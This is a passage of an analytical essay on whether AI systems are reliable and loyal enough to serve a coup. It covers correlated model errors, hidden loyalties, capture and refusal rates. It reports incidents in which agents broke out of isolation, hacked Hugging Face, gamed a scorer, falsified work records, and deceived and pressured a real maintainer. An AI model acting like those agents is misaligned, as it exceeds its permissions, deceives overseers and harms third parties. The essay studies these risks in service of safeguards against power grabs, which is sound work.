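Davidson conceded that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to put it in charge of a robot army. But he held to the Forethought report's position that unnoticed misalignment would not prevent the coup, though the AI might later replace the new ruler. In his view, then, success in alignment research mainly affects who rules after the coup. He made an exception for the case where everyone knows that alignment is unsolved. Solving it would then make a coup more likely, because it would remove a good reason not to attempt one.

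This concession limits the modest view more than it would seem from the individual orders in the minimal coup. If a system that sorts files has goals of its own, it can do a would-be ruler only so much harm, and he can replace it when he finds out. But when he arms a robot army, he risks anything it might do with its weapons, including things he never ordered. Drones sent to clear a street, for example, are still armed after they finish that narrow task.

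A president who merely suspected a problem could automate part of the army and keep enough human units to defeat the machines if they turned on him. But those units could also defeat loyal machines if their officers decided to resist the coup.

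## Why mistakes and disloyalty are different problems for a ruler

Human units held in reserve protect a president from machines that turn on him, but they do little about machines that go to the wrong street by mistake. He needs better maps, spare machines or clearer orders to deal with mistakes like that. Most people would call both kinds of machine unreliable, and a president who knows only that his machines fail 10 percent of the time can't tell which problem he has.

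When a loyal AI system makes mistakes, a ruler can reduce failures by giving the same job to several systems or having the work reviewed. If a drone sent to block a bridge fails 10 percent of the time, and failures are independent, three drones will all fail only 0.1 percent of the time. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten cuts an error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent.

None of these measures works if all three drones have a hidden goal of keeping the bridge open. A reviewer with the same goal will approve the sabotage, and a simpler order won't help because the drones understood the first one. Rulers who keep rival armed services rely on those services having different motives, so that one will report on another.

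Disloyalty can also look like incompetence. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an AI with a secret loyalty could help its real master fully while deliberately doing worse work for everyone else. A head of state who relied on such a system might think it was merely mediocre and not suspect disloyalty.

### A hundred units and one fault

If each of 100 autonomous units has an independent 10 percent chance of failing on the day of a coup, about 10 will fail. The chance that 20 or more fail is about 0.2 percent, and the chance that half or more fail is roughly 6 in a trillion trillion. A plotter who needs 70 working units can count on having them.

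Now suppose that all 100 units run the same model, and that the 10 percent is the chance that a fault in the model disables every unit. The average loss is still 10 units, but the plotter has a 90 percent chance of losing none and a 10 percent chance of losing all of them. Adding another hundred units running the same model would not improve his odds.

Copies of one model are closer to this second case. They have the same training and parameters, so they differ only in what they perceive, the instructions they receive and a little randomness in how they choose their outputs. Some failures will still be independent, such as mud on one camera or an error in the map of one district. But if training has given the model a wrong idea of what "secure the building" means, every copy that receives the order will misunderstand it in the same way. Randomness may not help much. *Correlated Errors in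 Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on computer code written by language models, in which neither more randomness nor different prompts fixed the lack of variety in a single model's output.

Disloyalty is even more likely than mistakes to be shared by all the copies, since a hidden goal would normally come from training rather than from something that affects a single machine, such as mud on a camera. Davidson and colleagues point out that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems.

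### Buying from several developers

The obvious precaution is to buy from several developers. Suppose five developers supply 20 units each, and each developer's model has an independent 10 percent chance of a disabling fault. Compared with buying all 100 units from one developer, the chance of losing the entire force drops from 10 percent to 0.001 percent, but the chance of losing at least 20 units rises from 10 percent to 41 percent. Splitting the order therefore helps someone who can manage with 60 units, since he will have them more than 99 percent of the time, but hurts someone who needs all 100.

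Models from different developers probably don't fail independently, though. Kim and colleagues studied the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A ruler who buys better models may therefore get fewer mistakes, but more of the remaining ones will be common to all his suppliers.

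In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found something similar when he asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, he cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. The models' figure may be high partly because he measured error as the difference between forecast and outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50 percent every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the wrong answers in the multiple-choice tests may also tempt people. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested loyalty. Still, their results make it hard to assume that a second supplier's model would make independent judgments.

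If half of each model's 10 percent risk came from a cause shared by all five, the chance of losing the whole force would be about 5 percent. That is half the risk of relying on one model, but 5,000 times what it would be if the five models' risks were independent.

Errors that models share also make them worse at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same error. So an honest mistake can get past a checker for much the same reason that sabotage can. But a system does not try to hide an honest mistake, so a person who looks at the right case can find the fault. The developer can then correct it in every copy.

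Using several developers creates problems for a would-be ruler besides the expense. His forces must work together despite running different software, and each supplier is another group of people who might discover the plot or might have planted a loyalty of their own in the AI. If each of five suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of having planted one, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one has. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers because it would make a coup harder, so a ruler who did this to protect himself against a common fault would also be adopting a safeguard against coups.

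### Why rulers hire fools

Rulers have often had to choose between ability and loyalty in their human subordinates. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) give a simple version of the model they introduced in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011). The challenge to a dictator's rule is weak with probability *θ* and otherwise strong, and he relies on a lieutenant to tell him which. The lieutenant always recognises a strong challenge, but he recognises a weak one only with probability *λ*, which measures his competence. Otherwise he mistakes it for a strong one, and the dictator wastes money fighting it.

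A strong challenge succeeds only if the lieutenant changes sides. If he does and the challenge really is strong, he collects a bribe *b*. If it turns out to be weak, the dictator survives and punishes him, at a cost to him of *c*. Staying loyal is worth 0. A lieutenant who thinks the challenge is strong will betray the dictator if

*b* > *c*(1 − *λ*) × *θ*/(1 − *θ*).

Suppose half of all challenges to a dictator are weak, and the punishment for a failed betrayal is 10, in the same units as the bribe. A lieutenant with a competence of 0.9 will change sides for any bribe above 1, while one with a competence of 0.2 will want more than 8. When the more competent lieutenant sees a serious threat, there is a 91 percent chance that it is real, so changing sides is fairly safe. The less competent one often mistakes weak challenges for serious ones, so if he changes sides, there is a 44 percent chance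 that the dictator will survive and punish him. The dictator can't solve this by promising to punish successful traitors, because he will have already lost power.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) reaches a similar result by modeling the subordinate's career. In each period, a subordinate does a job, such as running economic policy, and also chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. A subordinate who is out of work may find a post again after the dictator falls. These future posts are the "outside options" of the title, and subordinates who can expect one lose less when the dictator falls. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal, and dictators who care about economic performance hire more competent people and rule for a shorter time.

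Research on China has found evidence of both a trade-off between loyalty and competence and a way around it. Egorov and Sonin cite Bai and Zhou, who found that the Cultural Revolution purged the most competent members of the elite. They also cite Mattingly's study of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army, which found that the regime favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience when its concern shifted from foreign to domestic threats. But other research they cite found that after Mao the Communist Party avoided the trade-off by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them within the party. That solution needs a stable institution, which a leader who is dismantling a constitution may not have.

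In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. So he favors loyalty over competence even more, and gets worse decisions. A servant who is both competent and loyal would therefore be most valuable to the most repressive rulers.

### A servant with no other employer

An AI system might seem to be that servant. If it has no use for a bribe and no career to advance, *b* is 0 and it never changes sides, however competent it is. Zakharov's mechanism doesn't apply either, since the system gains nothing from a post under the next ruler. The ruler could then use the most capable system available without giving up any loyalty.

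The same formula shows that an AI's loyalty can depend on the bribe being worth exactly nothing to it. Fear of punishment restrains a human lieutenant, but, as Harari's reviewer observed, nobody can send an AI to the gulag. If the AI does not mind anything the ruler could do to it, *c* is 0 as well, and so is the right-hand side of the inequality. Any gain would then be enough to make betrayal worthwhile, at every level of competence. An AI would therefore be more loyal than any human lieutenant if it had no goals of its own, but might be less loyal than all of them if it had even a slight goal that a rival could advance.

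Disloyalty might not even require a rival. *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, by Gehlbach, describes a model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the subordinate himself can try to take the ruler's place. The ruler first decides whether to have a right-hand man at all. Most rulers who have one choose somebody neither too able nor too inept, as Stalin did with Molotov. A very competent ruler can risk having a very competent deputy, as Atatürk could in Turkey. But a ruler too inept to be confident of winning a power struggle may do better with no deputy, because he would have to share so much to prevent a coup that the help would not be worth it. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin of Uganda.

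This model fits an AI with goals of its own better than the earlier models do. Even a ruler like Atatürk would be in Amin's position next to a system that outperforms the best human experts. But Amin knew roughly what an ambitious general would want, while a ruler who doesn't know his AI's goals can't tell what share of the spoils would keep it content.

So a ruler doesn't have to choose between loyalty and competence with an AI that really lacks ambitions, but an AI that only appears to lack them is more dangerous the more competent it is.

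### Refusal and capture

A system may also refuse an order because the order is illegal. Such a refusal is not a mistake, since the system has understood what the ruler wants, and it need not involve a hidden goal or loyalty to a rival. Davidson and colleagues write that people's reluctance to carry out unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. They recommend law-following weapons, which would keep that check and would sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists that it is legal.

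An open refusal at least shows the ruler that the system won't obey him. Spare units won't help if every copy has learned the same rule, but he may be able to persuade the system to see the case differently. Davidson and colleagues warn that military leaders could use AI to write careful justifications that would persuade their weapons to support a coup. Such a justification would not repair a faulty drone or change the goals of a scheming one. A leader with enough authority over the developers could also order them to train the system to obey him instead. The president in Davidson's scenario does roughly this before the machines enter service.

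Capture happens when an outsider takes control of a system that would otherwise have obeyed the ruler. The outsider might be a hacker, a foreign government or an employee of the developer who planted a loyalty in the system before delivery. A rival who wants to win over a human army has to persuade or bribe many soldiers, but one who gains control of a robot army's command system may not need to persuade anyone, because the machines will then obey him. Training the machines to be more faithful to their operator doesn't protect the ruler if someone else can become the operator.

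Using several suppliers may protect a ruler less against capture than against an ordinary fault. Davidson and colleagues think a small group with a large enough lead in cyber capabilities might find weaknesses in many different systems at once. Capture also gives an AI something like the outside option it seemed to lack, because the next ruler can put the same machines to work as soon as he controls them, whether or not they have any reason to prefer him.

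### Which failures each view has in mind

The demanding view is mainly about disloyalty. When Filan imagined a company head who was 95 percent sure of his AI, the remaining 5 percent was the chance that the system as a whole had hidden goals, not the share of copies that would disobey while the rest carried on. Capture and faults common to every copy raise the same worry, because they too could make the ruler lose everything at once.

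The modest view of how reliable AI must be concerns scattered mistakes, which a ruler can tolerate or correct. It compares these mistakes with the refusals and self-interest of human followers. Franco could survive a disloyal general because the others were unlikely to turn on him the same day.

A plotter who hears that his machines are 90 percent reliable still doesn't know whether to go ahead, because the figure could describe two different risks. If about ten in a hundred will break down, he can order a few more. But if there is a one in ten chance that all hundred answer to somebody else, ordering more would only give that person a larger army.

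## What tests and incidents show about AI obedience

The published evidence on whether AI systems follow orders comes mostly from low-stakes tests and a few incidents in the summer of 2026 when AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. None of it involves a power grab, but it gives some idea of how often AI systems carry out orders that people would refuse, and what they do when they don't obey.

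### Dishonest orders

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine subordinates in a game where players report a die roll and earn more for higher numbers, so they earn most by always reporting a six. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report the rolls. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 human agents, whom they paid to comply, and to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

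Humans and machines nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, Llama obeyed 79 percent of the time and the other three models 98 percent. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which players declared their earnings and paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest instructions, and the machines roughly 60 to 95 percent. In the die game, the gap remained when the researchers gave the machines the instructions meant for humans and vice versa.

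Reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong usually reduced their compliance but didn't eliminate it. A flat prohibition on misreporting in that particular task, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best, but a would-be ruler who writes the instructions would leave it out.

This is good evidence for the modest view's claim that AI only has to do better than human followers, but it covers a narrow kind of order. A player who cheats in the die game gains a few cents, and neither game involves violence. The models are also old. The result applies best to clerical work, such as falsifying a tax audit, and much less to a robot soldier facing a crowd.

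Köbis and colleagues also found that people cheat more through a machine if they don't have to spell out what it should do. About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When they could set a dial on a machine anywhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, only about 15 percent chose full honesty. A ruler still needs some officials to direct his AI systems. An official who would never forge a tax return might give a system the goal of recovering as much tax as possible from a list of newspapers.

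### Requests for help in gaining power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with 576 requests for help changing who holds power. The requests were set in workplaces, governments, fiction and elsewhere, and each stated a goal without saying how to achieve it. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, and 23.6 percent of those in which the user would take it from someone else. In the second group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 percent when the loser was one person to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society.

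The models helped with most requests to take power from a society, but the researchers counted partial help as help, and not all of the requests were sinister. Models also refused about 20 percent of comparison requests unrelated to power, and those that refused often in one category tended to refuse often in the others. A model's general caution may therefore explain much of its result on the test.

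The odds that a model refused to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the request came from an AI agent instead of a human. If public models behaved the same way in a government, a ruler might meet more refusals by having one AI system pass his orders to others than by giving the orders himself.

In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 requests inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. But when Hall asked for routine code changes that plainly served an authoritarian project, all five models complied nearly every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Claude Opus 4.6's refusal to improve a program for finding and disrupting political dissidents was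 a rare exception.

Davidson and colleagues had worried that an AI system would fail to recognise a coup if someone split it into innocent-looking jobs. In Hall's tests, nobody had to hide the purpose. Language models scored the tests, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgment, but the difference between direct requests and coding work is too large for small scoring errors to explain.

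A system that doesn't refuse may still do less than the ruler wants. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on real examples of authoritarian states' attempts to influence opinion abroad. Most models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others produced a milder version of it. Toning down an order while appearing to follow it is much like shirking by a human official, whatever the cause.

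### Who can remove a refusal

A public model's refusals are weak evidence of how a version trained without them would behave. A model learns to refuse because its developer rewards it during training for declining certain requests. Anyone who controls the training can leave this part out, or train the model further until it stops refusing. Many developers also run separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous uses, and they can switch these off. Hall points out that a company leader who could change a model at will might gain tremendous power, and no test of the public version would show this.

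Less restricted versions of AI models already exist for legitimate purposes. OpenAI gave investigators a "rail-free version" of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to help with their analysis for the inquiry described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested models with their developers' filters switched off, which its *Incident Report* describes as common practice in such evaluations.

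An operator can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models with a simple authoritarian system prompt (standing instructions from the operator). The prompt pushed 15 of them towards promoting authoritarianism.

How often models refuse also changes from one release to the next. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes tests of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. In an earlier round of tests, in August 2025, even the most cautious model had tried in about a quarter of cases. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on clearly harmful topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests, including some about mass murder.

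Refusals are a bigger obstacle for a customer than for an owner. A company head can have engineers remove them, but then depends on those engineers to keep quiet. A president has to persuade or compel a developer to remove them, as in Davidson's scenario of the obedient robot army. Even a model that never refuses may do things nobody ordered.

### Agents that went beyond their orders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents operated under reduced safeguards.

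Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to complete by the permitted method, so they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers by a forbidden shortcut, but they did not submit those answers because they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out more about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI had never set up a check of these records, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers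 they already had.

In an early statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In August, it said their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be true if the models were optimizing more for a passing score than for completing the exercise. That would be worse for a ruler than excessive zeal, because a police drone with the same habit might make a street look clear instead of clearing it.

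The agents' written reasoning shows that they often knew they were acting outside their instructions. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting the activity to a human, but found none in which an agent did so.

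The agents also took orders from one another. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments posted on the main message board while it was active. Some agents with little time left agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, because the results would help the others. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and one researcher thought that might explain this behavior, but METR did not investigate the cause. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that were already on the board some hours before the attack joined in. Copies of one model can fail together because they share a flaw, and these copies could also recruit one another.

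OpenAI was slow to stop this, even though it had a large staff and no need to hide what it was testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Agents had used similar message boards since May. After their activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI paused some evaluations and wiped the message board. It approved a restart on July 7, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

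AISI had a similar experience later that month when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models that had open internet access. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then created false identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

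AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it whether it could deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. This only partly explains the behavior, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It links the case to recent incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, and warns that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authority in research settings, as well as from people misusing public models.

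### Signs of scheming

A system that breaks the rules to pass a test may have no hidden goals of its own, so it is not necessarily scheming. METR found concealment in the Hugging Face case, where at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their work and about 7 percent falsified some entries. The falsified entries that METR found were small trials and easy to spot. Agents that explained why they wanted to tamper were targeting the automated scorer.

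The agents showed few signs of intending to deceive people, and those signs were weak. One was an agent's labelling of a malicious change to Hugging Face's files as "isolated diagnostics". The agents also discussed their cheating quite openly in their written reasoning and did not seem inclined to alter it, whereas a careful schemer would probably have kept its plans out of it.

The AISI case looks more like scheming. When someone publicly challenged the Mythos 5 agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an AI agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. But the deception served the task AISI had set, and there is no sign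 of a longer-term aim.

These investigations could easily have missed a hidden goal. METR admits that successful enough tampering might leave no trace in the records. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. They also could not test the internal research model in new situations, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, search the training data and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see how the models' behaviour changes.

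Suppose a search of 1,300 independent records finds no scheming. If the search detects every case, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate of scheming is below about 1 in 430. If it detects only one case in ten, that upper bound rises to about 1 in 43. Neither bound applies to a system that would scheme only once it had real power, because no agent in the sample had such power.

### What a would-be ruler could put up with

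Most of these agents worked hard towards something close to their assigned goal and ignored limits on how to reach it. A ruler who is openly repressing his opponents might not mind this. If he orders an AI to find out who is funding an opposition party, he may be happy for it to break into a bank without asking. He might also be reassured that none of the hundreds of agents that noticed wrongdoing told a human, although few could see an easy way to do so.

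An AI that breaks its limits is much more dangerous in a covert plot, because it can expose the plotter. The plotter might split the work among many agents so that none sees the whole plan, but the agents at OpenAI were also supposed to be isolated, and they pooled what they knew. They left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could use to reconstruct much of what had happened. Extra break-ins also give outsiders more chances to notice the plot. AISI discovered its own incident because its security team spotted unusual internet traffic.

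In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. If a plot consisted of ten jobs, each carrying the same risk independently of the others, Mythos 5 would have about a 90 percent chance of taking unsanctioned action at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol about a 25 percent chance. The rates might be much lower for easier work or with clearer instructions. But a single lapse could ruin a plotter, for example if an agent posted public messages inviting other agents to collaborate, as one of AISI's agents did.

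## How much error each part of a power grab tolerates

If a would-be ruler's machines fail one time in ten, the consequences depend on what the machines are being used for. A surveillance system that misreads a face can scan it again the next day, but the harm is irreversible if an armed robot fires on the wrong people.

The table compares the main kinds of work that Davidson and colleagues expect a would-be ruler to use AI for. The entries are rough judgements and assume that the AI is loyal but makes mistakes.

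| Part of the power grab | Length of the task | Does anyone notice a failure? | Can the ruler try again? | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Seconds to minutes per person | Wrong arrests often come to light, but missed opponents may not until they act | Yes, every day | Low for a ruler in office, high for a plotter who misses an informer |
| Propaganda and persuasion | Minutes per conversation, months per campaign | Slowly, through polls and votes | Yes with the public, rarely with an officer | One unconvinced voter, or one officer who reports the plot |
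| Cyber operations | Hours to months | The attacker may not know that someone has seen him | Until the defenders notice | Anything from wasted effort to exposure |
| Routine administration | Minutes to days per case | Usually, because people complain | Usually | A delay or a wrong payment |
| Armed enforcement | Minutes to hours per order | At once | Rarely | Deaths, defections or the collapse of the attempt |
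| Overall planning | Months to years | Often too late | Seldom | Possibly the whole attempt |

Some short tasks tolerate very little error. Robots might clear a street in an hour, but a single mistake could turn the army against the ruler. A pension office runs for decades, but it handles separate cases, and an error in one seldom affects the others. We therefore can't tell from an AI agent's time horizon alone whether it is good enough for a particular part of a plot.

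### Half a million wrong names

Suppose a country of 50 million people has 10,000 active opponents of the regime, and a surveillance system flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. Its list has 9,000 opponents and about 500,000 other people, so fewer than 2 percent of the people on it are opponents.

Most names on the list are wrong because opponents are so rare. Catching 99 percent of them would add only 900 correct names. To make even half the names correct, the ruler would have to cut the rate of false flags from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,500. A second check that kept 90 percent of the opponents and cleared 90 percent of the others would shrink the list to 8,100 opponents and about 50,000 others. But a checker that shares the first system's errors would clear far fewer of the people wrongly flagged.

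A ruler might simply arrest everyone on the original list. In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), Gregory, Schröder and Sonin argue that a rational dictator with poor information about his enemies will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies. They tested this model against Stalin's three great campaigns of repression, using formerly secret Soviet archives. In an earlier version, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007), the dictator expects to be overthrown if the share of enemies in the population passes some limit, so he removes people until he thinks the share is safely below it.

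Soviet records show that special tribunals had about 1.6 million people executed or sent to camps for political offences in 1930–32 and 1937–38, or 1.5 percent of the adult population. The arrests in the example would cover about 1 percent of the whole population, so Stalin's police worked on a similar scale without computers. They also had quotas to fill, which they could do without an accurate list. In July 1937 the security chief in Western Siberia proposed almost 11,000 victims for the most severe category of punishment, and Moscow allotted him 5,000.

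More recently, police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out suspicious people. According to secret bulletins obtained by ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, the system flagged 24,412 people in about a week in June 2017. Police sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested another 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that they put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet act on 5,508. Leaving out those 5,508 and a few hundred whose outcome is unclear, police detained almost nine in ten of the rest.

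China's government called the documents fabricated, but an expert in authenticating such papers told ICIJ that they were genuine. Officials had orders to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion, so a doubtful flag was enough to detain someone. Human Rights Watch's analysis of a record of detentions known as the Aksu List, republished by IFEX, strongly suggests that most people flagged by the system were detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour. This does not show how often the system erred by the government's own standard, because the government may have wanted to detain people for praying or travelling abroad.

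Some mistakes may be useful to a regime. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that investigations in Xinjiang spread fear partly because they seemed random, so people could not tell when they were safe. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* makes a similar argument using Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. But fear deters opposition only if staying quiet is safer than opposing the regime. In the example it still is, because the system flags 90 percent of opponents and only 1 percent of other people. If it flagged half of everybody, obedience would offer much less protection.

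The argument against indiscriminate repression is that it makes enemies. Arresting everyone on the list removes 9,000 opponents, but it also takes away half a million other people, whose families and neighbours had not been opposing the regime. If one in 55 of these wrongful arrests turns a relative or neighbour into an active opponent, the ruler ends up with more opponents free than he started with.

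Stalin's campaign against wealthier peasants shows how large the backlash can be. In 1930, the Soviet security police recorded 13,754 mass demonstrations in the countryside, with 2.5 million participants. Peasants were also resisting the seizure of their farms, so mistaken arrests explain only part of the unrest. The government won by sending in special police forces and activists from the cities. Stalin could tolerate inaccurate lists because he had people who would use force. A ruler who replaced those people with machines would need the machines to handle uprisings that his surveillance system had helped cause.

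A system accurate enough for a police state may not be accurate enough for a plotter who does not yet hold power. Suppose he wants to identify the ten officers, among 500 in the capital, who would report a coup. The same system would wrongly flag only about five of the others, which he could easily tolerate. But its chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and missing even one could end the plot.

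### Persuading a public and persuading an officer

AI systems have already beaten skilled people at changing strangers' minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

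The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and earned bonuses for doing well. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models beat them by another 4.6 points. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

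Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made many more factual claims. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, debaters with extra coaching matched it. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A propagandist could therefore tolerate a system that often gets its facts wrong, at least until somebody publicises the errors.

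In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. This shows that AI persuasion can change behaviour, although donating up to £1 is very different from supporting an unlawful government.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. If a campaign held one such conversation with a tenth of all voters, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first and about 0.2 points several months later. That could matter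 just before a close vote, but a ruler who wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to people, and most people, unlike the study's participants, have not agreed to a 14-minute conversation about politics.

These results apply better to the public than to officers deciding whether to join a coup. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and they risked nothing by changing their minds. An officer risks prison and usually knows the colleagues whose advice he would take. If Singh is right about coups, he also cares more about whether other officers will follow the plotters than about whether the plotters have a good case. So an AI that is excellent at arguing for a tax policy might still be poor at convincing a colonel that a neighboring garrison has already changed sides.

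Failing to persuade an officer is also much more dangerous than failing to persuade a voter, whose vote just stays the same. Suppose an AI approaches ten officers who oppose a coup and does as well as it did with opponents in the experiment. About five would change their minds, and any of the other five could report the proposal.

An AI adviser that officers had trusted for years might be more persuasive than a stranger, but nobody has tested this in an army. Davidson and colleagues considered extremely powerful persuasion as a separate route to a coup, but they left it out of their main scenarios and did not judge how plausible it was.

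### Mistakes that can be corrected, and some that can't

People harmed by an administrative mistake usually report it to the office that made it. If an AI system underpays a pension, the pensioner complains and a clerk corrects the payment. A government can function with many such errors as long as people still dare to complain. A ruler who jails critics may stop receiving these complaints and wrongly believe that his offices work perfectly.

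Some administrative work has a deadline that makes mistakes hard to correct. Davidson and colleagues worry especially about loyal AI replacing staff in bodies that check executive power, such as electoral commissions. Tallying votes is as clerical as paying pensions, but if the AI produced impossible totals on election night, with observers watching, the ruler could not quietly correct them the next morning.

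Cyber operations vary even more in how much error they tolerate. A ruler trying to read an opponent's messages may fail several times without anyone noticing, and can keep trying. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state stages a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, makes it look like the work of a foreign power, and uses it to justify emergency powers. If investigators traced the attack to him, he could not recover by staging another.

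Hacking an army's robots to stage a coup would also leave little room for error. A partial failure would leave some armed robots under the army's control and warn its commanders. The hackers would need almost complete success on a single day, even if they had months to prepare and could repeat much of that work.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a plan has twenty steps that all have to succeed, and an AI system completes each one 95 percent of the time. On average, one step will fail. If failures are independent, the whole plan has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of succeeding.

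Now suppose someone notices every failure and the system gets one more attempt, again with a 95 percent chance of success. Each step then fails only if both attempts do, which happens 0.25 percent of the time, and the plan's chance of success rises to 0.9975²⁰, or 95 percent. Noticing failures and retrying adds almost 60 percentage points to the ruler's chance of success, even though the AI is no more reliable on each attempt.

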